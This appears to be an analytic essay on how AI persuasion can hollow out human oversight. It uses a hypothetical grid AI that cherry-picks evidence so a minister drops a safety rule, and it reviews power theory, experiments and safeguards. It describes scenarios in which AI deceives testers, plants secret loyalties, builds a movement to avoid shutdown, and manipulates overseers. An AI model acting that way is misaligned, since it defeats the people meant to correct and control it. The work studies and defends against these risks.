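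Figures from the 2026 American midterm elections support this. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI agents to exchange text messages with voters, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. If each conversation had moved the voter by 12.9 points, as in the experiments, average opinion among everyone the firm texted would have moved by 0.15 points. If that effect then faded at the rate seen in the experiments, about 0.02 points would remain after ten months.

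In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for larger effects in the midterms and found none. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

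The reply rate is better evidence than the polls. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as which voters agree to answer them, and October's polls would already have included any voters whose minds an advertisement changed in September. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements, and there is no election without them to compare. Still, the results make an effect anywhere near 10 points implausible. Most of the money also went on advertisements, whereas the striking laboratory results come from conversations. Tadepalli notes that 10–20% of the voters who replied to the chatbot stayed engaged for an hour or more. He counts this as a weak result, but an hour is several times as long as a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though those voters may have been doing other things between messages.

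His other evidence concerns foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on such operations documented five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many had their own accounts reply to their posts because nobody else did. The operations OpenAI caught may have been clumsier than those it missed, though it would be odd if any successful ones had left no trace in public debate.

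Real voters also hear the other side. In most of these experiments, participants heard from only one persuader. If the grid company's AI told voters that the sign-off rule causes power cuts, the engineers' union could reply, with or without an AI, that the rule prevents accidents. Hackenburg and colleagues see a risk even when both sides can use AI, because the companies that supply it could decide which positions their models will argue for. The union would be at a disadvantage if its chatbot declined to discuss grid safety.

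People also become harder to persuade when they know what a message is for. An AI label did little in the experiment described earlier, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. CBS News reports that most American states don't even require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

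### What chatbots told voters in the midterms

A campaign that changes a chatbot's answers can reach voters more easily because they ask the questions themselves, so it doesn't have to interrupt them. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

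It can be easy to change what chatbots say about a candidate. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him and left out his focus on small businesses. He published a Q&A page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history with his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes an election for the Denver area's regional transit board that chatbots seemed to have no information about. One candidate created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, so that the site would list the race.

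Run for Something, a progressive group that supports first-time candidates, has built a tool to monitor chatbot answers about those candidates. Jordan Haines, its chief technology officer, told WTOP News (*How AI is starting to influence political campaigns*, 2026) that chatbots often search the web before answering, so their answers draw on detailed policy pages on a candidate's website. They rarely draw on paywalled articles. The same question in another language can produce different sources and a different answer.

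These candidates were supplying true information that the chatbots lacked, but the method doesn't require the information to be true. A grid company that published a long, clear page on delays caused by the sign-off rule could expect chatbots to draw on it, particularly if the engineers' account were in a paywalled technical journal. The AI would then reach voters through the chatbots, without it or the spokesman appearing.

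Chatbots can also invent things on their own. Marketplace mentions a documented case in which a chatbot offered a voter in a Scottish election a nonexistent candidate. In the same election, a chatbot gave the wrong electoral district for a voter's address. Nobody seems to have planted these errors, and a voter could discover them by looking at the ballot paper. A false story about why the power failed in January would be harder to discover, because voters would have no similar document to check it against.

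*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a study of what ChatGPT told real users. In the last days before the vote, 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked it the same questions from their own accounts. They asked with the memory feature on, which let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, and with it off. Two other AI models then rated how far each answer favoured a party.

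With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to people who asked for voting advice. This seems to conflict with McQue's report and with Haines, who finds chatbots "surprisingly willing" to recommend candidates, but the audit covered only one chatbot over four days, and its results are preliminary.

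A lean towards each user's own side would push voters slightly apart, but it would largely cancel out across the country. An AI working to remove the sign-off rule would need its answers to lean the same way for everybody. The audit is more useful as an example of how small a measurable lean can be, and of how it can lie in what the answers to different accounts emphasise. A user who read one of these answers could not have seen what a different account's answer would have emphasised.

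The answers also changed quickly. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the researchers repeated the test with 167 people about a week after the election, this time asking ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. It now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. None did afterwards. The change in wording from "should I vote" to "should I have voted" may explain part of the difference. Still, an official who had checked a chatbot's answers in October would have had a poor idea of what voters were reading after the election.

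### How public opinion reaches the minister

Voters can influence the minister without changing what she believes about the grid. She may be convinced that the engineers prevent accidents and still drop the rule because she thinks she would lose the next election if she kept it. Her decision depends partly on what she believes the public will accept, and an AI might change that belief even if it could not change her view of whether the rule is useful.

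The AI could make it politically safe for the minister to drop the rule by getting voters to stop caring about it, which is probably easier than getting them to want it gone. She might hesitate if she expected 70% of the country to protest, but not if she expected indifference.

Small shifts matter when opinion is nearly evenly divided. If 51% of voters want to keep the rule, losing one percentage point produces a tie. Kalla's covert chatbot shifted its users' views by about that much over eight weeks, but every voter in the country would have had to use it to move national opinion as far. If 60% want to keep the rule, she wouldn't notice a one-point loss.

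The minister, though, sees public opinion only through a few signs, such as letters, petitions, polls and what people say to her at meetings. These can change much more than opinion does. Suppose 60% of the country's five million voters want to keep the rule, and her letters are in the same proportion, with 300 for it and 200 against. An AI then gets another 1,000 people to write against it. Now 80% of her letters oppose the rule, although only one voter in 5,000 has done anything new, and those voters may have disliked the rule all along.

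Some evidence suggests that AI can produce such signs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which Hackenburg also led, found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues draw on this work when they say that AI can get people to sign petitions and give money. They add that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information, which change opinions best, are less effective at getting people to act. The minister may therefore see a petition grow because somebody has become better at collecting signatures, not because the public has changed its mind.

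Fake accounts that persuade nobody may still make a view look popular. Tadepalli cites the Midas Project's discovery of hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and he doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He is probably right about ordinary readers, but a member of a minister's staff who scrolled through the replies to gauge the public mood could be misled just by believing that the accounts belonged to real people.

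AI can also shape what politicians learn about voters' opinions. The AI agents that text voters for campaigns record what those voters care about, and campaigns can receive full transcripts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, says this will let campaigns know their districts better than ever before. He may be right, since 35,000 conversations are far more than a volunteer could hold. But no politician will read that many transcripts, so she will probably see a summary. If the grid company's AI summarised customers' calls for the minister, it could choose which opinions to include, just as it chose among the nights of last winter.

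Voters may pass on a chatbot's claims themselves. Haines told WTOP News that people used to ask canvassers about things they had seen on social media, and now ask whether what ChatGPT said about a candidate is true. A voter who asks the minister why the sign-off rule keeps causing power cuts may have got the idea from a chatbot that got it from the grid company's website.

A survey of randomly chosen voters would protect the minister against floods of letters and fake accounts, because it reaches people who never write to her, but it wouldn't help if the AI had changed what voters think by telling them only about the delays. To detect that, she could also have the survey takers ask whether people have heard of any case in which an engineer stopped a dangerous operation. If hardly anyone had, she would know that the public had judged the rule by its delays without knowing about the dangerous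 operations it had stopped.

### Whether officials would respond the same way

None of the persuasion experiments in this section tested officials making official decisions. Most participants were people who take online surveys for money. The midterm evidence concerns voters and candidates. The closest experiment on officials is Kreps and Kriner's test of AI-written letters to American legislators, described earlier, which measured replies rather than changes of mind.

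Officials might be harder to persuade. They know more about their subject, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among well-informed people. They have staff who can check a claim, and they are used to dealing with people who want something from them. They also have more to lose than the study's participants, who risked only a few pence of a £1 bonus.

On the other hand, the main obstacle in real campaigns, getting people's attention, hardly applies to officials. A voter can ignore a text message, but the minister has to listen to somebody before she decides about the grid, and the spokesman already has an appointment. In that respect, her situation is closer to the laboratory, where participants sat through the whole argument, than to an election. Like them, she may also hear only one side during the meeting.

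Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with its own aims could persuade the people who audit it. Researchers could test this by asking serving civil servants to decide whether to relax a safeguard in an invented case, and having a human colleague give some of them a briefing drafted by an AI with a covert goal. Some of the civil servants should also be able to question an engineer, since a real ministry could arrange that within a day.

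## When uncoerced agreement still means loss of control

Suppose the minister responds to the briefing as people in those experiments responded to the AI. She agrees with it and signs an order dropping the sign-off rule. Nobody threatened her, she could have refused, and the decision is legally hers. Whether the AI really made it depends partly on what it means to have power over someone, which political scientists have argued about since the 1950s.

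### Three accounts of power

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn when they would have driven straight on, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right has none, because they would do so anyway. Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. If the Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 10% chance when he doesn't, the appeal gives him a power of 0.3 over that vote.

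Dahl restricted his definition to relations among people, but the same calculation works for an AI. If the minister has an 80% chance of dropping the rule after reading the AI's briefing and would have had a 30% chance without it, the AI's power over her decision is the difference, 0.5. Dahl's measure doesn't depend on the influencer's intentions, so it applies whether or not machines have them.

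Dahl studied politics in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way when people openly disagreed. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. A researcher who used this method at the energy ministry would find no sign of the AI's power, because the minister and the spokesman agree, which leaves no open disagreement to study.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that researchers who study only decisions overlook the questions that never come up for decision. It describes school administrators in a small American town who kept quiet about their grievances, knowing that the town's leaders held different values and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. Similarly, an AI that drafted the minister's agenda could include whether to drop the sign-off rule this year or next, but leave out whether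 an AI should run the grid at all.

Bachrach and Baratz used the word "power" more narrowly than Dahl, only for getting someone to comply by threatening her. They call it manipulation when the target complies without recognising who wants something from her or what it is, and they treat this as a kind of force because she has no real choice. In their terms, the AI would have manipulated the minister but had no power over her. They also describe "false" authority, in which someone complies because she wrongly believes that there are good reasons for the request. The minister would be in this position if she wrongly assumed that the company's engineers could back up the briefing.

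In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third account, in which power works by shaping what people believe and want. He suggested this might be the "supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4*, 2013). People whose desires have been shaped this way have no quarrel with the powerful, so there is no conflict to observe and no grievance to keep off the agenda. Lukes thought such power could be hidden even from those who hold it. This would cover a language model whose slant nobody intended.

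The minister's case fits Lukes's account best, but Dahl's definition covers it too, because it doesn't require open conflict and a briefing that changes what she wants can also get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't. Lukes mostly adds that power can lie in shaping what people want, and Dahl's comparison with what she would have done otherwise helps to check whether the AI had that power. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the view that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, not powerful. If the minister had already decided to drop the rule to save money, the AI got what it wanted by luck.

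### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person can dominate another without interfering with him. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may let the slave do as he likes for years, but he could interfere whenever he chose, so the slave still depends on his goodwill. Pettit counts deceiving people and manipulating their beliefs as interference, along with force and threats.

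On this view, an AI that controlled everything the minister learned about the grid could dominate her even if all its briefings so far had been fair. She would still depend on the AI to keep them fair.

Pettit objects to power that the people subject to it can't check, so the mere ability to deceive someone doesn't amount to domination. The minister's doctor could lie to her, but he can lose his licence for it, and she can ask another doctor. Domination also requires someone or something that can choose whether to interfere. A model trained on lopsided data may therefore mislead her without dominating her, although a person who could retrain it at will might dominate her through it.

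### From approval to control

Human approval is supposed to keep people in control of what an AI does. The argument that the minister's approval may fail to do this has four premises:

1. Human approval secures human control only if the person would have refused had the relevant facts been different.
2. The minister can respond to the facts only through what she learns about them.
3. An AI that determines what she learns can give her the same picture whatever the facts are.
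4. If the picture is the same, she will approve whatever the facts are.

If the premises are true, her approval doesn't show that she is in control. She may still have made the right decision, but she would have approved it even if it were wrong.

In the first premise, the relevant facts are those that would matter by the official's own standards, since people disagree about which facts are relevant. A minister who believes that a human should approve every major change, however safe the AI is, would keep that rule whatever the test results showed. She would still be in control, because her decision doesn't depend on safety.

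The AI could change those standards too. Suppose she used to think that a 1% yearly risk of a major blackout was too high, and the AI has persuaded her to accept 10%. Her approval would still depend on the facts, since she would refuse at 20%, but the AI would have chosen the point at which she refuses. The first premise therefore states only a minimum condition for control. Control also requires that the AI stop when she refuses.

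The third premise is the most likely to be false in practice. Few officials get all their information from one source, and some facts are hard to hide. If the capital lost power for a night, the minister would know about it without a briefing. But she wouldn't notice a dangerous switching operation that an engineer had stopped, because nothing would have happened. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions about safeguards, because safeguards leave little visible trace when they work.

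The same reasoning applies to voters. In IWM's *When and how is power visible in politics?*, an interview with Lukes, the interviewer argues that power that distorts people's picture of reality threatens their ability to use democratic power in their own interests. If most voters want the sign-off rule gone, the minister has a democratic reason to drop it. But their support isn't evidence that dropping it is safe if they would have wanted it gone even with an unsafe system.

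### Would she have refused?

The first premise suggests testing whether the minister would have refused if the system had been unsafe. This means imagining that the system is unsafe, with the AI's way of writing briefings unchanged, and working out what the minister would then have read.

The list of dark nights fails this test. If the AI had proposed more dangerous changes last winter, the engineers would have refused more of them. But the list contains only nights when waiting for a signature delayed a repair, so it would have looked much the same, and she would probably have signed the order anyway. If an engineer who had been on duty could have telephoned her, he would have had more to report, and she might have refused to sign.

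The test often gives a degree rather than a yes or no. In the earlier examples, the minister initially thought there was a 30% chance that dropping the rule was safe, and she would drop it if her estimate reached 50%, so without further evidence she would keep it. The table gives two figures for each kind of evidence the AI might supply. The first is the AI's power over her in Dahl's sense, which is how much the evidence raises the chance that she drops the rule. The second is the chance that she drops the rule if this is safe, minus the chance that she drops it if this is unsafe. For the second figure, 1 means that her decision always matches the facts, and 0 means that it doesn't depend on them.

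| Evidence the minister sees | The AI's power over her | How closely her decision follows the facts |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly accurate test | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The easy test, which three in seven unsafe grids pass | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Four good results picked from ten trials | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Four good results picked from twenty trials | 0.96 | 0.06 |

In the last two rows, she takes the good results at face value because she doesn't know how many trials there were. The AI only has to run ten more trials to turn a decision that depends partly on the facts into one that barely depends on them, and she would see the same four results either way.

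The accurate test also gives the AI some power over her, since she would have kept the rule without the test. But she drops the rule only when it is safe to do so, which is what she wants, so power in Dahl's sense is not enough to show that she has lost control. She would be no better informed if the AI told her nothing, because she would keep the rule on every grid, safe or unsafe, and score 0 in both columns.

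#### Why her record can't settle it

Nobody can rerun last winter with an unsafe AI, so an investigator might look at the minister's past decisions instead, though these can mislead. Dahl imagined a senator who always copied a powerful colleague's vote. Their voting records would be identical, so a researcher relying on them would rank the two men as equally influential. If the minister has followed the AI's advice 50 times out of 50, she may be deferring to it, or both may be responding correctly to the same facts.

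The AI may also be adapting to the minister. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will get them all passed without having any power over Congress. Similarly, if an AI proposed only what the minister already wanted, she would accept every proposal, but she would be the one with the power.

A few refusals don't prove that the minister is in control either. Suppose the AI makes 100 proposals and she refuses ten. If those ten were dangerous, her refusals protected the country. But if the AI's goals didn't depend on those ten, her refusals did nothing to hinder it.

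It would help to know who had each idea first. In another of Dahl's examples, a company's senior staff always obey its president, but every policy he announces turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. If the minister first mentioned dropping the rule a week after the idea appeared in one of the AI's drafts, that would be weak evidence of the AI's influence, because the AI might have been responding to complaints she had also heard.

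### Three objections

#### All beliefs depend on other people

The minister has never inspected a transmission line and relied on other people's reports long before the grid company had an AI. All ministers depend on others for information, so that dependence alone does not mean they have lost control.

An official's decision can still be her own even if an AI caused the belief behind it. The accurate test caused her belief, and her decision still followed the facts. Whether the decision is hers depends on whether her sources would have told her something different if the facts had been different, and whether she had other sources who could contradict them.

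The objection also shows that the problem isn't unique to AI. However safe the system was, engineers who feared for their jobs might warn her that dropping the rule was dangerous. If she heard only from them and kept the rule, her decision would fail the same test.

#### It insults people who agree

Telling the minister that an AI manufactured her agreement suggests that she can't think for herself. The same accusation can also be used to dismiss anyone who disagrees. A campaigner for the sign-off rule could say that every opponent had fallen for the AI's briefings, and no opponent could prove otherwise.

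Lukes faced a similar complaint, because he held that people can be unaware of their own real interests. *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) discusses the criticism that he defines interests by what people would want in hypothetical circumstances, so the result depends heavily on who imagines those circumstances. *Lukes on power* (Understanding Society, 2010) quotes Lukes as insisting that claims about real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute.

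People who seem to have accepted someone else's power may also be pretending. The political scientist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, and argued that they often pretended to consent in public and expressed their dissent elsewhere. The grid company's engineers might likewise praise the AI in meetings and complain about it in the canteen.

The objection defeats the claim that people must have been manipulated because they reached the "wrong" conclusion, but not the counterfactual test, which concerns how information reached them and requires no view about their intelligence or real interests. Even a brilliant minister who saw only four good results from twenty trials would be missing the other sixteen. The obvious response is to show her those results rather than overrule her. If she still wanted to drop the rule after seeing them, there would be much less reason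 to call her agreement manufactured.

#### A benevolent adviser might decide better

Suppose the minister makes 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions on her own, and 5 when she follows the AI. Someone who wants a reliable grid might prefer her to follow it, whether or not she remains in control.

This defeats the claim that losing control always leads to worse decisions, but it doesn't show that she still has control. If the AI's aims are good, her approvals may follow the facts closely, but only because of those aims. One could extend the counterfactual test by asking whether she would notice, and start refusing, if the aims changed. If she wouldn't, she is in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.

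How much that matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is disloyal and will use one of the 100 decisions to cause a disaster, while giving equally good advice on the rest. Following it would avoid 15 ordinary mistakes but carry a 5% chance of disaster. The minister would do better not to follow it if the disaster did more harm than 300 ordinary mistakes. A badly timed repair is easy to fix, so the minister could reasonably let the AI schedule repairs. The case for following it is weaker when it recommends removing the people who could stop it.

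A minister might also hand over a decision deliberately. She is exercising her control if she understands how the AI works, lets it schedule repairs and can take the job back next month. But if she only discovers later that she has been approving whatever it suggests, she didn't choose to hand over the decision.

### Three imagined routes to power

Writers on AI risk have imagined how people might lose control while keeping their titles and their right to refuse. These thought experiments don't show that this is likely, but they help identify what would have to be true for uncoerced agreement to hand power to an AI or to the person behind it.

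#### The assistant everyone likes

In one short story, a company called MegaAI develops an assistant named Friendlyface, which is programmed to ask users for confirmation before acting. MegaAI's safety team suspects that Friendlyface has a hidden goal, but the company gives the team only four weeks to prove it. The team finds nothing conclusive, so the company releases the assistant, which improves people's health, work and marriages.

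Later, MegaAI's finance chief admits that each morning she reads the emails Friendlyface has written for her and says "send", sometimes without knowing who the recipient is. She worries that the directors have become puppets. The chief executive answers that revenue is soaring, and the technology chief says people depend on electricity too. The finance chief eventually resigns, and the remaining directors become figureheads who follow the assistant's suggestions. The assistant keeps building data centres whose purpose nobody else understands.

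The finance chief would confirm almost anything Friendlyface asks her to, so her approval fails the counterfactual test. The comparison with electricity misses her point because Friendlyface, unlike a power supply, chooses whom she writes to.

The story depends on a hidden goal surviving testing and on good results keeping people from asking questions. The second assumption is plausible up to a point, since officials may come to trust an adviser that is usually right. But even in the story, good results don't stop everyone from objecting, and Friendlyface resorts to coercion, cutting some opponents off from their bank accounts and having others jailed or killed. Two further assumptions are that governments fail to regulate AI and that developers don't pause. The story is presented as an example, not a prediction.

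#### The company chief and his loyal AI

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, also published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In it, the head of a leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. He uses an unmonitored AI to give the company's other models a secret loyalty to him. To get the access this requires, he tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies.

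The government then sets up an oversight committee, which votes on the company's decisions. Some members think about taking more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Rival companies test the AI for hidden loyalties and find none, because it can recognise the tests and deceive the testers. It writes speeches for almost every ambitious person, but it writes better ones for the chief and his allies. By the end, Chinese diplomats negotiate with the chief first, and the presidents of China and the United States hold a ceremonial meeting only after the real decisions have been made.

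The committee can vote against the AI's proposals at any point, but its members would have voted the same way whether the AI was loyal to the company or to the company's chief, because they couldn't tell the difference.

The AI Futures Project assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has, that one company is far ahead of its rivals, and that its chief wants power and takes the opportunity to gain it. The group acknowledges that the first two assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to instil a goal reliably without being able to check the result. Team members' guesses at the chance that a company chief uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%, which reflects how little evidence there is to base them on.

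The second assumption matters most for the committee. If its members could check the AI's goals, they could discover its loyalty to the chief and vote accordingly. The chief can't check those goals either, so he can't tell whether the AI serves him or is using him and will later turn on him. He may think he has fooled the committee without realizing that the AI has deceived him too.

#### Building support first

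In a third scenario, an AI can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't safely seize factories or power stations, because it runs in only a few data centres and people could switch it off if they caught it trying. It therefore builds a political or religious movement to protect itself. The scenario's term for this movement is a "memetic cocoon", where a meme is an idea that spreads from person to person.

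The movement gives its followers friendship, income and a sense of purpose, and gives the most committed a faith. Its success attracts others who don't believe in it but want the benefits. Eventually, shutting the AI down would hurt so many people that no government dares to propose it. The AI waits until then to start building the physical means to pursue its own goal.

The scenario follows the three accounts of power in reverse order. The AI first shapes what people want, as Lukes described. Shutting it down then disappears from the political agenda, as Bachrach and Baratz would expect. Open conflict comes last, when the AI's opponents have little chance of winning. Even if its followers knew all along that they were supporting an AI, they would fail the counterfactual test if they would have supported it just as strongly whatever it planned to do later.

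The main assumption is a long period in which AI is very good at persuading people but can't yet take control of physical infrastructure or quickly improve itself to the point where it could. The scenario also requires that only a few organisations have such AIs, since a rival AI might otherwise find a faster route to power. Its author is very uncertain about it and rates current systems 3 out of 10 for their ability to influence people.

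People can become attached to an AI. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, some users demanded it back. But wanting a chatbot back is a much weaker commitment than joining a movement to protect it from the government. Covert persuasion has also had only small effects when measured outside short experiments, which is evidence against mass conversion by today's systems. An AI that needed only one minister's signature would have an easier task.

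## Human oversight when the overseer can be influenced

The energy minister can overrule the AI that runs the grid, so a human formally oversees it. But that power protects people only if she knows who is speaking to her, has some evidence that the AI didn't select, can refuse, and can reverse a decision that turns out badly.

In the power-grid case, the first condition fails because the official knows the spokesman but not the AI that writes for him. The second mostly fails too, because newspapers and voters mostly repeat what the spokesman told them, and the changes that engineers stop leave no visible trace. She still has the legal right to refuse, but it gives little protection if she would have read the same briefing about an unsafe system.

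Her decision is easy to reverse only until she acts on it. After that, she could restore the sign-off rule, but the engineers may have taken other jobs, and until the company replaced them she would learn about dangerous changes only from accidents. She could limit the damage by first dropping the rule in one small region, with an order that lapses after six months unless she renews it. Even this would fail if the AI wrote the briefing on whether to renew.

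Official guidance on AI often asks for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what the AI produces. Britain's AI Playbook, for example, tells officials to review and validate AI outputs, which assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. AlgorithmWatch objects that a person could technically meet a "human in the loop" requirement by skimming a page and approving it.

### Provenance statements

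A provenance statement shows who or what produced a briefing and the evidence behind it. A useful statement for the list of dark nights might read: "The grid company's AI wrote this page. It chose these 11 nights from 400 sign-offs last winter. The company would save money without the rule. No engineer has read this." The minister could then ask about the other 389 sign-offs and call an engineer.

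AlgorithmWatch discloses how AI was used in its own work on chatbots in government. One author used AI for research, developing arguments and writing. The other used it only at the end, to look for problems and omissions, and had the final say when the two disagreed about framing. This is much more informative than "AI-assisted", although readers still can't tell which arguments the AI suggested.

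In the experiments described earlier, naming an AI as the author hardly changed how persuasive a message was, but disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect. These results suggest that the statement should explain the purpose of the briefing and how the AI chose the evidence.

Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If the spokesman admits that his company would benefit, the minister may feel that refusing would amount to calling an old acquaintance dishonest.

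A provenance statement also depends on the knowledge of whoever signs it, and a deceived spokesman would sign a false one in good faith.

### Evidence from outside the AI's reach

The engineers could keep their own record of refused changes on a system that the grid AI can't alter, and send it straight to the minister, who would then have the evidence that the briefing leaves out. In the planted-goal experiment described earlier, the auditors who could only question the model failed to find the goal. The minister may likewise learn more from the engineers' record than from asking the spokesman more questions.

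It matters who runs such a channel. The Foundation for American Innovation wants a body outside the president's control to test government AI. It suggests giving the job to the Government Accountability Office or a new agency, and publishing the results where possible. It also says independent researchers could start now by testing the commercial models that congressional offices use.

Companies might welcome such tests. If an official pressed a company to plant a secret loyalty in its AI, the company could answer that outside testers would find it. That answer would be convincing only if the tests were good enough.

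The engineers' record has weaknesses too. Engineers want to keep their jobs, so they may describe a harmless change as a dangerous one. An auditor could check for this by reviewing a sample of their refusals. The record would also be much less useful if the minister's staff had an AI summarise it before she read it.

### Criteria fixed before the briefing

Before anyone briefs her, the minister could write down what evidence would persuade her. Suppose she decides to drop the rule only if at least seven of ten trials go well. If the trials are as informative as in the earlier example, an unsafe system would pass only 2% of the time, and a pass should raise her estimate that dropping the rule is safe from 30% to 92%.

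The criterion works only if the company can't repeat the trials in secret. If the company could run all ten trials up to 20 times and report the first pass, an unsafe system would pass 33% of the time. She needs to fix the number of trials as well as the score, and someone other than the AI should design them, since an unsafe system could pass an easy test however high the pass mark.

AI companies use criteria of this kind in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to testing models against performance levels chosen in advance, and then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses thresholds, but the company may count a risk as acceptable partly because other public models are just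 as capable and have weaker protections. By the same reasoning, the minister could drop her rule because a neighbouring country had dropped its rule.

Some room for judgement is sensible, because nobody can foresee every relevant fact. If the seventh success came on an unusually calm night, she should be free to ask for another trial. But if she departs from her criterion, she should explain why in writing, so that others can see whether the reason came from the AI's briefing.

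### Someone to argue the other side

An engineer or a second AI could make the best case for keeping the rule. The minister wouldn't need to know what the briefing had left out, because whoever argued that case would be responsible for finding it. The models of intermediaries described earlier give some theoretical support, since two biased messengers who reported separately could convey information that one alone would have blocked.

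The opponent needs access to the grid company's records, because someone who sees only the briefing can question its entries but can't produce entries that were left out. He also needs a fair chance to reply. The AI in the debating experiments made far more factual claims per conversation than an engineer could answer in a meeting, so the minister could limit each side to one page and three main claims.

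A second AI could keep up with the first, but it might share the first one's bias, particularly if both came from the same developer. The two might also cooperate if they had aims of their own. But a human opponent whose job is to defend the rule will find arguments for it even when it is useless, and a minister who always settles halfway between two speakers will be wrong in those cases.

An easier version is to ask the same AI the question in several ways, as AlgorithmWatch and German federal guidelines recommend. An official could ask what problems the rule has caused and then what problems it has prevented. This should help more with a model that follows the slant of the question than with one whose goal is to remove the rule.

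### Records of prompts and meetings

If officials' prompts were on file, a reviewer could rerun them with one detail changed and see whether the advice changed too. AlgorithmWatch did this with prompts it had invented. A reviewer could also compare prompts and answers across a ministry. If 40 officials ask similar questions and receive the same slanted answer, each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone reads them together.

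In the power-grid case, the most revealing prompt is the spokesman's request to "brief the minister on what the sign-off rule costs us". That request would be in the company's records, so the minister would have to make access to those records a condition of accepting AI-written briefings. If the AI had an aim of its own, the spokesman's prompt might look entirely fair, and the reviewer would have to compare it with what the AI left out of the briefing.

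Officials can avoid leaving a record by using a chatbot on their own phones. Research that AlgorithmWatch cites suggests that undocumented use is already widespread in public administration. Fear of embarrassment could increase it, since an official who expects her prompts to appear in a newspaper may stop asking basic questions on her work computer. Giving the records to a confidential auditor first would reduce that fear, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. AlgorithmWatch also asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork, which probably depends on whether anyone reads the records before the decision takes effect.

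A contact register lists who met an official, when and about what. It would show that the minister met the grid company's spokesman nine times before her decision, but not that an AI had prepared him each time, unless the form had a field for it. Even without that field, a record of nine meetings with the company and none with an engineer would give Parliament a reason to ask what she had heard about refused changes. The register would miss an AI that reached her through her own staff, because nobody records a colleague as an outside contact.

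### Warnings during a conversation

The safeguards so far depend on people looking for problems with a briefing. Software might instead flag manipulation as it happens. One such interface, DISARM, produced the notices that reduced a chatbot's influence in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. They then chose one of the topics they had rated low and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages about it. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to covertly steer them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could draw on 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false scarcity, and five hidden incentives.

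All 488 participants talked to the same manipulative chatbot, but 238 of them also had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant words and showed the tactic, the hidden incentive and how the tactic might work. A summary in the style of a nutrition label gave totals for the whole conversation.

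Participants without the DISARM interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, while those with it moved 3.3 points. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, but the interface made people more suspicious of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the chatbot had good intentions was 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without it. The interface also reduced people's willingness to act on the chatbot's advice, but by less than it lowered their opinion of its ethics and reliability.

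Even with DISARM's warnings on screen, participants carried on with the conversation without pushing back in about 40% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% and asked for sources or proof in about 1%. Participants who went along with the chatbot more often also tended to move further towards its conclusion, but this may only mean that people who are hard to persuade argue more.

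#### Why the result may not carry over

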